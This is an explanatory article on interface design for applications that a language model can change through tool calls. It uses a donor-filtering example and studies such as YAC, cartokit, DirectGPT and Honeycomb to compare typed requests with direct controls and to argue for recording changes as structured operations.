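# Designing interfaces that let users see and correct what a language model changes in an application

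## What it means for a language model to change an application

Many applications now contain a language model that can act on the application as well as answer questions about it. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model filters a dataset, restyles a chart, edits a customer's record or puts an item in a shopping cart. Software that takes requests this way has a natural-language interface. Unlike a menu item, which does the same thing every time, a sentence can lead to many different changes, and the software may not make the one the user meant. So designers have to work out how users will see what changed, tell whether it matches what they wanted, and correct or reverse it if it doesn't.

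Suppose a research portal holds a table of 200 tissue donors, linked to a table of the samples they gave. A user types "show me old donors with liver samples", and the model sets two filters. One keeps the 80 donors aged 65 and over, and the other keeps the 50 donors with at least one liver sample. The user didn't give an age, so the model chose the cutoff of 65. The screen shows the 18 donors who pass both filters. With a cutoff of 60 it would show 24, and with a cutoff of 70 it would show 11.

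### State, tool calls and operations

The request leaves the donor table unchanged, with all 200 rows still there. It changes the *application state*, the stored values that determine what an application shows and holds, such as active filters, chart settings and records. The list of active filters was empty before the request and now has two entries. The state need not include the number 18, because the software can calculate it from the filters and the tables. In an application that edits records, a wrong change to them damages data instead of hiding it.

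A model changes the state through *tool calls*. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments, and the model replies to the user's request with a structured request to run one of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model the user's request and the available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application's code executes it; the application sends the output back; and the model writes a final answer or makes further calls. A model that carries out a task through a series of such calls is an *agent*.

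For the donors, the two calls might look like this:

```
FilterData(table: donors,  field: age,   min: 65)
FilterData(table: samples, field: organ, values: [liver])
```

FilterData is a tool in YAC ("Yet Another Chatbot"), a prototype that Lange, Gao and colleagues (2025) built for finding biomedical datasets. YAC combines a chat panel with a dashboard of linked charts. FilterData accepts either a range for a numeric field or a list of permitted values. Filters also apply across related tables, so filtering for liver samples also limits the donor list to people who gave at least one.

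An *operation* is one structured change to application state, with a named type and explicit arguments. Each tool call in the example produces one operation, but tool calls and operations are distinct. A call that counts the rows in a table changes nothing, and a call that names a nonexistent field should fail a check and also change nothing. When the user drags an age slider, the software performs an operation without the model. Users need to know about the operations, since those determine what is on the screen.

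Once the model has made its call, the state contains a minimum age of 65. Unless the designer arranges otherwise, it doesn't record that the user said only "old" or that the model picked the number.

The model may not belong to the company that designed the screen. Google (2026) documents WebMCP, a proposed way for a web page to register tools, with names such as `checkout` or `filter_results`, that an agent in the user's browser can call. Chrome is running a public trial of it. The draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not a standard of the W3C, the web's main standards body. AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to the part of an application that users see, is based on a similar idea. AG-UI's *State Management* defines state as a structured object that persists across interactions and that both the agent and the visible application can read and modify. Because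 both can change the same state, a user who looks at a filter can't assume they set it.

### Three ways the result can be wrong

If the list of donors isn't what the user wanted, the model may have made a mistake. It might have dropped the liver condition and left 80 donors on the screen, or filtered on the wrong column. Columns are easy to confuse in real data. For example, one of the biomedical datasets in YAC has fields called `age_value` and `gestational_age_value`. Developers can prevent malformed calls with tools such as OpenAI's "strict mode", which makes the model's arguments fit the declared format. But a valid call can still be the wrong one, because a minimum age of 56 fits the format as well as 65 does.

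The request may instead have been ambiguous. "Old" doesn't specify a number, and Lange and colleagues, who use nearly the same phrase as an example, point out that it has no single correct reading because users mean different things by it. With a cutoff of 65, the list has seven donors too many for someone who meant 70 and six too few for someone who meant 60. It would be odd to call 65 a mistake in either case. Designers were building controls for switching between readings well before large language models, as in the charting system DataTone.

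The remaining possibility is that the user hadn't yet decided what they wanted. Lange and colleagues describe a user who asks for donors older than 85, gets too few records, and realises that the age limit has to change. In the running example, suppose the user needs at least 20 donors for a study. The model interpreted "old" as the user would have, but only 18 donors match. Asking "what age do you mean by old?" beforehand wouldn't have helped, because the user would have answered 65 and needed to see the result to learn that this limit gave too few donors.

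The interface needs to respond differently in each of these cases. The user has to find and fix an error, choose between readings of an ambiguous word, or try several cutoffs and compare the results. But the screen can show a list of donors and a count in all of them, and the user can't tell from the count which case applies.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Interface researchers' standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist Donald Norman. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* lies between what the user wants and the commands the system accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the system displays and the user's judgement of whether the goal has been met. Designers bridge the gulf of execution by making commands match the way the user thinks about the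 task, and the gulf of evaluation by making the display easy to perceive, interpret and compare with the goal.

Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the only meter shows the current level, so the operator has to watch it and calculate the rate. A second meter that shows the rate removes that work. Showing only "18 donors" also leaves out what the user needs, and it is worse than the first meter because the user can't work out the cutoff from that number. The user would have to open the individual records and find the youngest donor, and even that gives only an upper bound on the cutoff.

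Typing a request makes the gulf of execution much narrower, because the user doesn't need to know that organs are in the samples table or that the portal calls this a filter. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that language models narrow this gulf in general but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because their output is probabilistic and harder to interpret. They add a *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a user's initial intention and a prompt that will produce a good result. It includes not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect back. They say that older accounts of interaction mostly took the user's intention as given. That assumption is a poor one here, because the user asks for donors over 65 and only then discovers that they need 20 of them.

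The little experimental evidence on language models that change applications fits the theory offered by Subramonyam and colleagues. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight people using an experimental Excel agent that paused after each step and highlighted the cells it had affected. Highlighting a change evidently didn't explain it, since four of the eight still complained that they couldn't see the logic behind the new values, which is a gulf-of-evaluation problem. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later ones, and three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. The participants were all aged 26 to 30 and frequent users of language models, so the proportions don't mean much.

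### Direct manipulation and mixed initiative

The main alternative to typing is *direct manipulation*, a term that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined. *Direct Manipulation* (1983) gives its central features: the object of interest stays visible; the user acts on it physically or with labelled buttons instead of writing commands; and each action is rapid, small and reversible, with an effect the user can see at once. Shneiderman's favourite example is driving a car. The driver turns the wheel, sees the car turn and corrects it along the way. A driver who steered by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES would have to type another command to find out where the car was pointing. A chat window that accepts "old donors" and answers "done" has much the same problem, which an age slider next to a live list of donors largely avoids.

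Hutchins and colleagues note that in a conversation, a person can refer to what someone said earlier but can't operate on it. A user can only answer a text reply in the chat with more text, but if the reply contains a working control for age, the user can operate it directly.

Direct manipulation leaves all the initiative with the user, but some of it is worth handing over. In *mixed-initiative interaction*, the user and an automated service both contribute to the task, and either can take the next step. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) illustrates this with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, weighed the benefit of helping against the disruption of intruding, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Acting made sense only when that probability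 was high enough for the expected value of acting to exceed that of doing nothing. If LookOut couldn't work out an exact day and time, it opened the most likely week of the calendar and left the rest to the user.

Horvitz's list of what goes wrong with agents begins with "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control, links this problem to the difficulty people now have predicting how a model will interpret a prompt. A poor guess does little harm when the user can easily see and correct it. In the donor example, the user can drag a guess of 65 to 60, but the same guess in response to "delete the old donors" could be disastrous.

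### What the interface has to provide

Lange and colleagues combine the two traditions. The model acts on a typed request, and the user then gets direct controls over the result. They wrote eight design requirements. Three concern which kinds of filter the system must support, and the other five apply to almost any application that a model can change.

| Requirement | What it asks of the interface |
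|---|---|
| Disclose | Make clear when and how the model's actions update the application state. |
| Adjust | Let the user alter what the model did, whether to settle an ambiguity, correct a mistake or respond to new information. |
| Complement | Offer each action in the mode, typed or direct, where it works best, and in both modes where it suits both. |
| Characterize | Let the user examine the subset that a filter produces and judge whether it is acceptable. |
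| Refine | Make the cycle of filtering and viewing fast enough to repeat many times. |

These are goals for one prototype, and Lange and colleagues didn't run an experiment removing them one at a time. The donor example can serve as a thought experiment instead.

Without Disclose, the list shrinks to 18 donors and the chat panel shows "Here are the older donors with liver samples," which would be equally true with a cutoff of 60 or 70. A user who meant 70 sees a plausible list and carries on. This is a *silent error*, a wrong change that produces a plausible result and no warning. The filters also stay on, so if the user next asks for a chart of causes of death, it will cover 18 people when the user may believe it covers 200. Persistent filters of this kind confused several of the 12 experts who tried YAC.

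Without Adjust, the user can read "age 65 and over" on the screen but can change it only by typing another request, which may not work. In YAC, a chat request to modify a filter adds a new filter to the current state, and the software shows only records that satisfy every filter. If the old filter stays in place, a user who types "make that 60" has two age conditions, at least 65 and at least 60, and the list silently stays at 18 donors instead of growing to 24. The user could easily conclude that there are no liver donors between 60 and 64, when there are six. Typing "make that 70" would correctly reduce the list to 11, because the new condition is stricter than the old one. Dragging the original filter's lower limit to 60 changes the existing condition, so the list shows all 24 donors.

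Typing and controls complement each other when the user can type the opening request and then move the cutoff with a slider. If typing is the only option, the user has to write a sentence and wait for every new cutoff. With only controls, the user has to find the organ field before filtering on it, and the dataset that Lange and colleagues used in their study has 320 fields across three tables.

Characterize is the requirement that designers could most easily miss, since an interface can show both filters and let the user edit them without showing what kind of group they select. Seven of the 18 selected donors are between 65 and 69, and six more donors are just below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff by five years would therefore add a third to the group, and raising it by five would remove more than a third. A chart of the ages of all donors with liver samples, with the cutoff marked, would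 show this, but the count of 18 doesn't. Lange and colleagues describe a similar case in a walkthrough with data on penguins. A researcher who wants equal numbers of each sex asks for the lighter birds. The filter selects them correctly, but a bar chart already on the screen updates to show roughly half as many males as females, so the researcher can see that it was the wrong filter.

Refine is about speed. It differs from Adjust because a control can be editable and still too slow to explore with. The user who needs at least 20 donors wants the highest age cutoff that yields them. With a slider and an instant count, they can drag down from 65 and stop as soon as the count reaches 20. If each attempt takes ten seconds, they may well jump to 60, see 24 donors and settle for that, leaving the study with younger donors than it needed. Lange and colleagues have in mind something like hundreds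 of rounds of filtering and looking within seconds, and typing is too slow for that.

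## Choosing between typed requests and direct controls

The Complement requirement is that designers offer each action in the mode where it works best, but it doesn't specify which mode that is. Theory from the 1980s about what makes controls easy to use still helps with that choice. The evidence on language models is more limited and comes mainly from two small experiments and one company's usage figures.

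### Why controls feel direct

Hutchins and colleagues argue that an interface feels direct when using it takes little mental effort, and they attribute that effort to two kinds of distance. *Semantic distance* is the gap between what the user wants and what the interface lets them express, and it is larger when they can't express it concisely. *Articulatory distance* is the gap between the meaning of an action and its physical form. Dragging a slider left to lower an age limit has little articulatory distance because the movement resembles the change. Typing "lower the age limit" has more because the form of the words doesn't resemble lowering.

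A language model mostly shortens the semantic distance, since the user needn't know the portal's terms. By contrast, a slider labelled `age_value` is easy to move but may be hard to recognise as the right one.

Hutchins and colleagues use the term *direct engagement* for the feeling of acting on the objects themselves instead of describing them to an intermediary. To create this feeling, a system has to let users operate on what it displays and respond without noticeable delay.

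Directness depends on the task, so choosing between typed requests and direct controls makes more sense task by task than for a whole application. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a piano is more direct than a violin for playing middle C, because it has a key for that note, but a violin is more direct for controlling vibrato, because the player touches the string. They also warn that practice can make an interface feel direct, just as good design can. They quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that their fingers have typed `dw`. That user's enthusiasm is poor evidence of how easily a newcomer could use vi.

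### The case for language

Hutchins and colleagues thought that a script would usually handle a repetitive operation better than direct manipulation, and that direct manipulation makes it hard to be precise or to distinguish one object from a class of objects. For example, it's easy to click on one donor but harder to click on "every donor whose samples all came from the same hospital", because that is a description and needs some sort of language to express it.

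Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, argued over how much users should delegate. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users could predict and control, with every action updating the display within 100 milliseconds. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department that showed unexpected lines of points. Clicking on the points showed that they were drug arrests from one county, all brought in on the same day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

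Maes, who had founded the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab, replied that computers were becoming more complex and their users less trained, and that designers couldn't keep adding sliders and buttons. Maes also said that some jobs, such as repairing a car engine, aren't worth doing yourself even with a perfect interface. But Maes had deliberately worked on problems where errors, such as recommending the wrong web page, did little harm, because agents that were always right would be very hard to make. Those agents also learned people's preferences and took the initiative, which goes further than carrying out a typed request.

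Shneiderman was dismissive of natural language, and pointed out that commercial products for querying databases in English, such as Symantec's Q&A, had disappeared. He had some evidence from *The Dynamic HomeFinder*, in which he and Williamson had 18 undergraduates search for homes using sliders and a map, using Q&A, and using a paper listing. The students were significantly faster with the sliders than with either alternative. Q&A was far worse at interpreting English than a modern language model, so that result can't settle whether sliders are still faster than typed requests. But typing can be slow even when there is no English to misread. In *Dynamic Queries for Information Exploration*, Ahlberg, Williamson and Shneiderman found that 18 chemistry students were also faster with sliders than with two interfaces where they filled in a form.

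By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman were close to agreement. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and Shneiderman accepted that they might work out of sight beneath a direct interface. He also complained that graphical interfaces still had no good way to record and replay a series of actions. Nearly 30 years later, people given both controls and a language model used the model for much the same purpose.

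### The cartokit study

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies cartokit, a program for making interactive maps. The user changes the map with menus, sliders and colour pickers, and cartokit writes the matching JavaScript code. The researchers added a text box for typed requests, which GPT-5 turns into the same kind of structured edit that the controls produce.

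The study had 18 participants who work with geographic data, 12 of them professional data journalists. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices, though many of the near-novices were expert mapmakers. Each person used three tools: cartokit with controls and the text box, cartokit with controls only, and the web version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran GPT-5. With each tool, they had up to 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*, then 10 minutes to make any map they liked from two datasets. The researchers varied the order of the tools and paired them with different maps. To finish the reproduction task, participants had to run the code in an online editor and get a map that met a fixed list of criteria.

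| | Controls and language | Controls only | Language only (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the reproduction | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 7 min 11 s | 5 min 17 s | Over 30 min |
| Workload when reproducing, from 0 to 20 | 4.86 | 4.33 | 10.02 |
| Workload when exploring, from 0 to 20 | 4.95 | 4.88 | 10.51 |

The workload scores are averages of participants' own ratings of things like effort, frustration and mental demand, and lower scores are better. Six of the nine people who didn't finish with Copilot gave up before the time limit.

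When participants could use both language and direct controls, they made 2,946 edits, of which only 181 (6.14%) were made through language. Fourteen of the 18 participants started with the controls. They said they usually already knew which control they needed, so describing the edit in words wouldn't have been faster.

### How much the study supports

The table's 18 completions with cartokit and 9 with Copilot don't show how much the controls helped, because the two tools also differed in other ways. Copilot returned whole programs, which participants had to copy into the editor, and more than half of the participants at some point got code that displayed no map. A new prompt could also break something that already worked. When one participant asked Copilot to colour some power plants by category, the new code did so but stopped sizing them by capacity. In cartokit, neither the user nor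 the model can produce an invalid program. Cartokit with its text box but no controls would have been a fairer test of language alone, but the study didn't include that condition.

Better agents have probably also narrowed the gap. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the reproduction tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It completed two of the three maps unaided and the third after two corrective prompts from a researcher, taking from 6 min 36 s to 20 min 36 s per map. Those times exclude the time spent writing the request, because the researchers pasted in their own task descriptions. Still, 50% is not a reliable estimate of what people can now do with language alone.

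Comparing the two versions of cartokit is cleaner because only the text box differs. The typical participant took 4 min 23 s longer with the text box, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 minutes faster to 7.5 minutes slower. The difference in workload was also too small to distinguish from zero. The text box didn't measurably help, and the study was too small to show whether it hurt.

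Language had little chance to help here, though, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were achievable with every tool, and everyone finished them with the controls alone. All 18 participants had used mapping or drawing software built on direct manipulation, while only 11 had used a language model for programming. The result might be quite different for someone who had to restyle 40 map layers, or who had never seen a mapping program.

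The 6.14% figure is a share of edits, and one prompt can produce several. Participants wrote 55 prompts, which made about 3.3 edits each. If each prompt counts as one action, prompts made up 55 of 2,820 actions, or about 2%. Neither percentage measures how useful the prompts were. Someone who tries three colours before choosing one has made three edits, while someone who gets nine tedious settings right with one prompt may have saved more time. Most participants tried the text box. Four didn't use it in the reproduction task and five didn't use it when exploring, but only one person skipped it both times. Many remarked on how slow GPT-5 was, so they might have used a faster model more.

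### What participants typed

Typed requests worked best for repetitive tasks. Setting the boundaries between colours on a map took six to nine entries, and one participant instead asked for breaks at 10-percentage-point steps away from zero. Others styled one layer by hand and then asked the model to copy the style to a second layer, allowing for differences in the data. This is similar to the recording and replaying that Shneiderman had wanted, but the user can also describe how the second case differs from the first.

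A few people typed requests because they couldn't find a control. One near-novice wanted to colour power plants by energy source, but the menu offered only numeric fields because the layer used a numeric colour scale. The participant asked how to show the power source, and the model made the three edits needed. But the second-slowest participant in the reproduction task, who struggled with the controls throughout, never typed a request because they weren't sure how to word one or whether it had to be technical.

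Several participants also typed requests that they suspected the controls couldn't handle, such as joining two datasets by location. Some were testing what the model could do. Ten of the 18 stopped using the text box after it failed or timed out, some after a single failure.

Participants who delegated a batch of edits had to check them. One participant asked the model to match one layer to another, saw that the result was slightly off, and used the controls to fix three settings the model had missed. Another asked for a map coloured by the Democratic lead and got one coloured by total votes. The map looked plausible, and the participant missed this silent error despite being an expert and looking at the map, the settings and the code on the same screen. Participants said that almost any error would cancel out the benefit of automating the work, so a typed request has to save more effort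 than it takes to check.

The controls helped people write better requests. Several looked at the visible menus to work out what they could ask for, and some kept them open while typing. The vocabulary also carried over to Copilot. Three of the four near-novices who completed the reproduction task with Copilot had used cartokit earlier in the session. Replacing the controls with a chat box would therefore remove something that helps users write good requests.

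### Pointing at the object and typing the action

A single action can also combine typing with direct control. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor for text, code and drawings in which the user selects an object and then types what to do with it. To replace a word, the user clicks on it and types "synonym". The software sends the model the surrounding passage for context, prompts it to rewrite only the selected part, and replaces that part with the answer, so nothing outside the selection can change. The user can also drag objects into the prompt, for example to draw a line from one shape to another. Each prompt then becomes a toolbar button that the user can apply to other objects.

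Twelve people with experience of programming and ChatGPT compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT, both running on gpt-3.5-turbo. The average task took 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 117 seconds with the replica. Without the time spent waiting for the model, the averages were 47 and 93 seconds, so most of the saving was in the users' own time. With DirectGPT, participants needed 1.9 prompts per task instead of 3.7, and wrote about 6 words per prompt instead of 20. They hit the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the replica.

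Three-quarters of the tasks were local edits, which suit an interface built around selecting things. The model was also weak by current standards. When participants asked the replica to remove the nose from a drawing of a face, it often removed the eyes too. A better model would make fewer mistakes like that, which would presumably narrow the gap.

Pointing is most useful when an object has no convenient name, and this should remain true with models newer than gpt-3.5-turbo. DirectGPT saved 78 seconds per task on text but only 27 on code. Participants explained that code is easy to refer to with a phrase like "the first inner for loop", whereas describing one word among many in a paragraph is awkward. In the donor portal, the user can type "liver". An odd cluster of points on a scatter plot has no name, so the user should be able to draw around it and type "what do these have in common?"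 Masson and colleagues note that typing "all red circles" may be easier than selecting each one, and when a task covered the whole text or image, participants completed it without selecting anything.

### Typed and manual queries at Honeycomb

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, so they can't show whether people keep typing requests once they know the controls. Some evidence comes from Honeycomb, a commercial product that lets engineers query records of how their applications behave. Users could already build queries by hand in a panel called Query Builder when the company added Query Assistant, which turns a question in English into a query the user can modify (Honeycomb, 2023).

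Honeycomb published results five months later in *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023). Among new teams that had used Query Assistant, 26.5% were still running manual queries in their sixth week, compared with 4.5% of new teams that hadn't used it. Teams that had used it were also more likely to create a complex query (33% versus 15.7%). New users typed many requests on their first day but almost none after a week. Honeycomb thinks people learn from the assistant and then "graduate" to the manual controls.

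That may be right, but the teams chose for themselves whether to use the assistant. A team keen to explore a new product will probably try its features and keep using it, whether or not the features help. A team that stays for six weeks also has more chances to try the assistant than one that leaves after two days, so staying could lead to using the assistant instead of the other way round. Honeycomb also designed the assistant to produce complex queries often, so some of the difference in complex queries may be the assistant's own output. The comparison would be much more convincing if Honeycomb had shown the assistant to a random half of new teams.

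The drop in typing is also ambiguous, since most of these teams had stopped running manual queries by week six and some had presumably left altogether. It is more informative that, in established teams, the person still typing was often new to the team or to a dataset. People also typed changes to existing queries, such as an extra filter. The first version hadn't supported this, and users asked for it within 30 minutes of the launch. So typing can also help experienced users and work for later requests. It can be quicker whenever the user wants to add something they would otherwise have to look for.

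Honeycomb has since shifted typed requests towards longer tasks while keeping the manual panel. Its *Meet Canvas* (2025) introduced an assistant that investigates a typed question by running several queries.

### Moving the age cutoff by slider and by prompt

For small adjustments, a designer can estimate the difference in time between typing a request and using a direct control without running a study. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) explains how to do this by listing each physical action in a task and adding up the times. Usability BoK, a reference site for usability practitioners, gives 0.28 seconds per keystroke for most users and 1.10 seconds to point at something with a mouse.

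In the earlier example, the user has 18 donors with a cutoff of 65 and needs at least 20. If cutoffs of 64, 63, 62, 61 and 60 give 19, 19, 21, 22 and 24 donors, the best choice is 62. We assume that the user checks all five cutoffs, reading each count takes 1 second, the slider updates in 0.1 seconds, and the model responds in 2.5 seconds, about what Honeycomb reported by late 2023. To favor typing, we count every small movement of the slider as a new act of pointing and allow no time for thinking about wording.

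| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 1.10 + 5 × (1.10 + 0.10 + 1.00) | 12.1 s |
| Five prompts such as "min age 64" (11 keystrokes with Enter) | 1.10 + 5 × (3.08 + 2.50 + 1.00) | 34.0 s |
| The same five prompts with an instant model | 1.10 + 5 × (3.08 + 1.00) | 21.5 s |
| One prompt, "count donors for each minimum age from 60 to 64" (48 keystrokes with Enter) | 1.10 + 13.44 + 2.50 + 5 × 1.00 | 22.0 s |

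The slider takes about a third as long as five separate prompts, and it would still be faster if the model responded instantly. The estimate also assumes that each new prompt replaces the old age limit, which wouldn't happen in YAC.

The single prompt in the last row does better because it covers the whole range at once. The effort it takes barely depends on the number of values, so on these assumptions it takes less effort than the slider once there are 14 cutoffs. But it returns only a list of counts, whereas the slider also shows which donors are added or removed as the cutoff changes.

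Typing is faster than using direct controls for the first request. Typing "show me old donors with liver samples" takes 38 keystrokes, or about 14 seconds including pointing and the model's response. A user building the same filters by hand has to find the organ field first. If the portal has 320 fields, as in the dataset that Lange and colleagues used, and the user reads half the names at a quarter of a second each, finding that field alone takes 40 seconds. A search box for fields would shorten this considerably, but only for users who know roughly what the field is called.

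### A procedure for assigning functions

A designer can work through an application one function at a time.

1. List the functions as users think of them, such as "narrow the list by age", instead of copying the list of tools that the model can call.
2. Check whether a newcomer could find the control. If it's one of hundreds, let users ask for it in words as well.
3. Count the steps it takes by hand. Add language if users have to repeat the same steps many times or apply them to several objects. The people using cartokit began to find it worthwhile at around six to nine entries.
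4. Ask whether users will want to change the value after seeing the result. If they will, provide a control, even if most people first set the value by typing.
5. Decide how users will identify the object. They can type a name or a rule, but if the object is just a place on the screen, let them select it and then type the action.
6. For anything people do many times a day, estimate the time in each mode, using the model's real response time.
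7. If a function still has only language, make its result appear in controls that the user already knows. A designer can also have the model generate a control for it, as the charting system DynaVis does.

For the donor portal, the assignments might look like this:

| Function | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find donors by age and organ | Both | Language finds the fields, and the filters then appear as controls. |
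| Move the age cutoff | Both, with the slider more prominent | Users try several values and need to see each result. |
| Remove one filter | Both, with a button on the filter | One click is quicker than describing which filter to remove. |
| Apply the same filters to another dataset | Language, with the new filters shown as controls | The job repeats many steps, and field names may differ between datasets. |
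| Examine an odd cluster on a chart | Selection, then language | The cluster has no name, but the question about it could be anything. |
| Stop the model while it is working | Button | The user shouldn't have to wait for the model to interpret a request to stop. |

These are first guesses, and some of them should be revised using usage logs. If users keep typing the same request, it should probably have a button. Low use of the text box is harder to interpret. It may mean the controls are good enough, but it can also have other causes. Some cartokit users gave up on typed requests after one error, and many Honeycomb users never noticed the text box, which was just below Query Builder.

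## Recording every change as a structured operation

In the donor portal, both the user and the model can set the age cutoff. It's simpler if the model emits the same operations as the buttons and sliders, because the same code can then display a change, let the user edit it, log it and reverse it, whether the user or the model made it. A developer could instead write separate code for each, so that the slider sets a variable and the model's tool runs its own database query. Both would show the right donors, but the slider might still show its old position after the model filtered the table, and a "remove filter" button written for the slider wouldn't remove the model's filter.

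### The two filters as operations

For "show me old donors with liver samples", the portal could record these operations:

| | Age filter | Organ filter |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `set_range` | `set_values` |
| Table | donors | samples |
| Field | age | organ |
| Values | minimum 65 | liver |
| Author | model | model |
| Time | 10:42:07 | 10:42:07 |
| State version | 7 | 7 |

The state version is a counter that goes up by one whenever the state changes. Both operations are marked with version 7 because that is the version the model read before writing them. The software applies them together, which produces version 8. If the user then drags the slider to 62, the software records another `set_range` operation on the same field, with the user as its author and 8 as its version.

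The model should supply only the type, table, field and values. The software can add the rest more reliably, since it has direct access to the sender and time of the operation. Storing the user's word "old" with the age filter also helps, because a reader couldn't otherwise tell from the record where 65 came from.

A `set_range` operation replaces any range already on that field, so typing "make that 60" would have the same effect as dragging the slider. In YAC, a typed request can't replace an existing range because the model can only add filters. But Lange and colleagues gave every filter the same form. If the user selects a region of a chart, YAC adds the same filter control to the chat as it does for a typed request, and changing either the region or the control updates the other.

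### Cartokit's edit language

The mapmaking program cartokit already recorded changes this way before it had a text box. Ziegler and colleagues represent a map's code as a starting program plus a sequence of edits:

```
e = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₁) e₀
```

Here e₀ is the starting program, each δ is one edit, and e is the program after all the edits from δ₁ to δₙ in order. They call an edit a *diff*, and the set of all permitted diffs is an *edit language*. Their method for adding typed requests works as follows:

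1. Define the edit language. Cartokit's diffs correspond to what its controls can do, such as choosing which column of data determines a layer's colour.
2. Constrain the model to that language. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *constrained decoding* blocks any token that couldn't lead to a valid diff. The rules can cover content as well as format. In cartokit, a colour must be a six-digit code, and a diff can refer only to layers and columns that exist.
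3. Apply each diff with a pair of functions. `patch` takes the diff and the current program and returns the new program. `recon` takes the same diff and the current map and returns the new map.

For example, a user might ask cartokit to show the Democratic vote share by precinct in a political colour scheme. The model could respond with four diffs:

```
layer type             →  choropleth (areas shaded by value)
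column for colour      →  pct_dem_lead
classification method  →  equal interval
colour scheme          →  red to blue
```

The user never mentioned equal intervals, so the model chose them. This choice is an ordinary diff, so it appears in the same menu the user would have used to make it.

The pair of functions makes cartokit fast, because it doesn't have to rerun the whole program after every edit. But the program and the map could drift apart if the functions disagreed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore prove that they agree for every diff. If P is the current program, the condition is roughly:

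```
run(patch(δ, P)) = recon(δ, run(P))
```

This means that editing the program and then running it gives the same map as running the old program and then editing the map.

The donor portal has a list of filters instead of a program, and a list of donors instead of a map. When the cutoff rises from 65 to 70, `patch` changes one number and `recon` removes seven rows. The remaining 11 donors must be the same ones the portal would find by filtering all 200 from scratch. Instead of writing a proof, a developer can apply thousands of random operations and compare the two results after each one. With only 200 donors, it would be even easier to skip `recon` and filter the whole table every time.

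Adding a natural-language interface to cartokit took 780 lines of code, on top of about 13,000. Of the new lines, 625 constrain the model's output and 155 handle the prompt box and display responses. That's only 6% more code, but cartokit already had an edit language and both functions. If an application's buttons change its data directly, the developer first has to rewrite them to emit operations, which could easily take longer than connecting the model.

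### YAC's tools and checks

YAC relies on ordinary tool calls instead of a formal edit language. A model called the orchestrator reads the user's message and a description of the data, then calls one or more of five tools:

| Tool | What it does | Changes the state? |
|---|---|---|
| CreateVisualization | Adds a chart or table to the dashboard | Yes |
| FilterData | Adds a filter | Yes |
| ClarifyVariable | Asks which of several similar fields the user meant | No |
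| Explain | Replies in text | No |
| Rebuff | Tells the user that YAC can't do what they asked, and suggests requests that it can handle | No |

Explain guards against made-up numbers by letting the model write a placeholder such as `row_count(donors)`, which the software replaces with the real count before the user sees the reply.

To draw a chart, the orchestrator passes a description to another model, which picks a chart type and the fields to show. Ordinary code then checks that the fields exist and looks for other mistakes, such as the same field on both axes. If it finds a mistake, it sends the error message back to that model and asks for a correction. The donor portal should check filters in the same way.

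Lange and colleagues preferred to have the model write a *declarative specification*, a structured description of the chart that the software then draws, rather than Python or JavaScript. YAC's interface ignores anything that doesn't fit the format. The software can also find the field names in the specification, build menus for changing them, and link every chart to the current filters. With code, the software would first have to find where the cutoff was stored before it could attach a slider to it.

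Ziegler and colleagues suspect that a model free to rewrite a program would gradually disable the controls, because it could add data structures and logic that none of the controls cover. They didn't build that version to test this, but the reasoning seems sound. Losing the controls would hurt users, who rely on them to fix the model's mistakes.

The same principle can apply to controls that a model generates. A2UI is a format that lets an agent add forms, charts and other interface elements to an application. Google's *Introducing A2UI* explains that the agent sends data instead of executable code and can request only components from a catalogue that the application's developers have approved.

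### Describing the result instead of the steps

Declarative interfaces also help agents that operate software through its screen. *From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of making the background blue on every slide in PowerPoint. An agent that imitates a human user has to click six controls in the right order. With the paper's system, the Declarative Model Interface, the model names only "Blue" and "Apply to All", and ordinary code navigates to them. The model can also set a scrollbar to 80% instead of dragging it and checking where it ended up.

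In tests on Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks, adding the interface to an existing agent raised its success rate by 29.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 67%, and reduced the number of steps by 43.5%. Most of the errors in clicking and navigating disappeared. Over 80.9% of the remaining failures came from the model's decisions, such as misunderstanding the task. The experiment didn't measure whether users find declarative changes easier to check, but a user can surely review "background: blue, all slides" more quickly than a list of six clicks.

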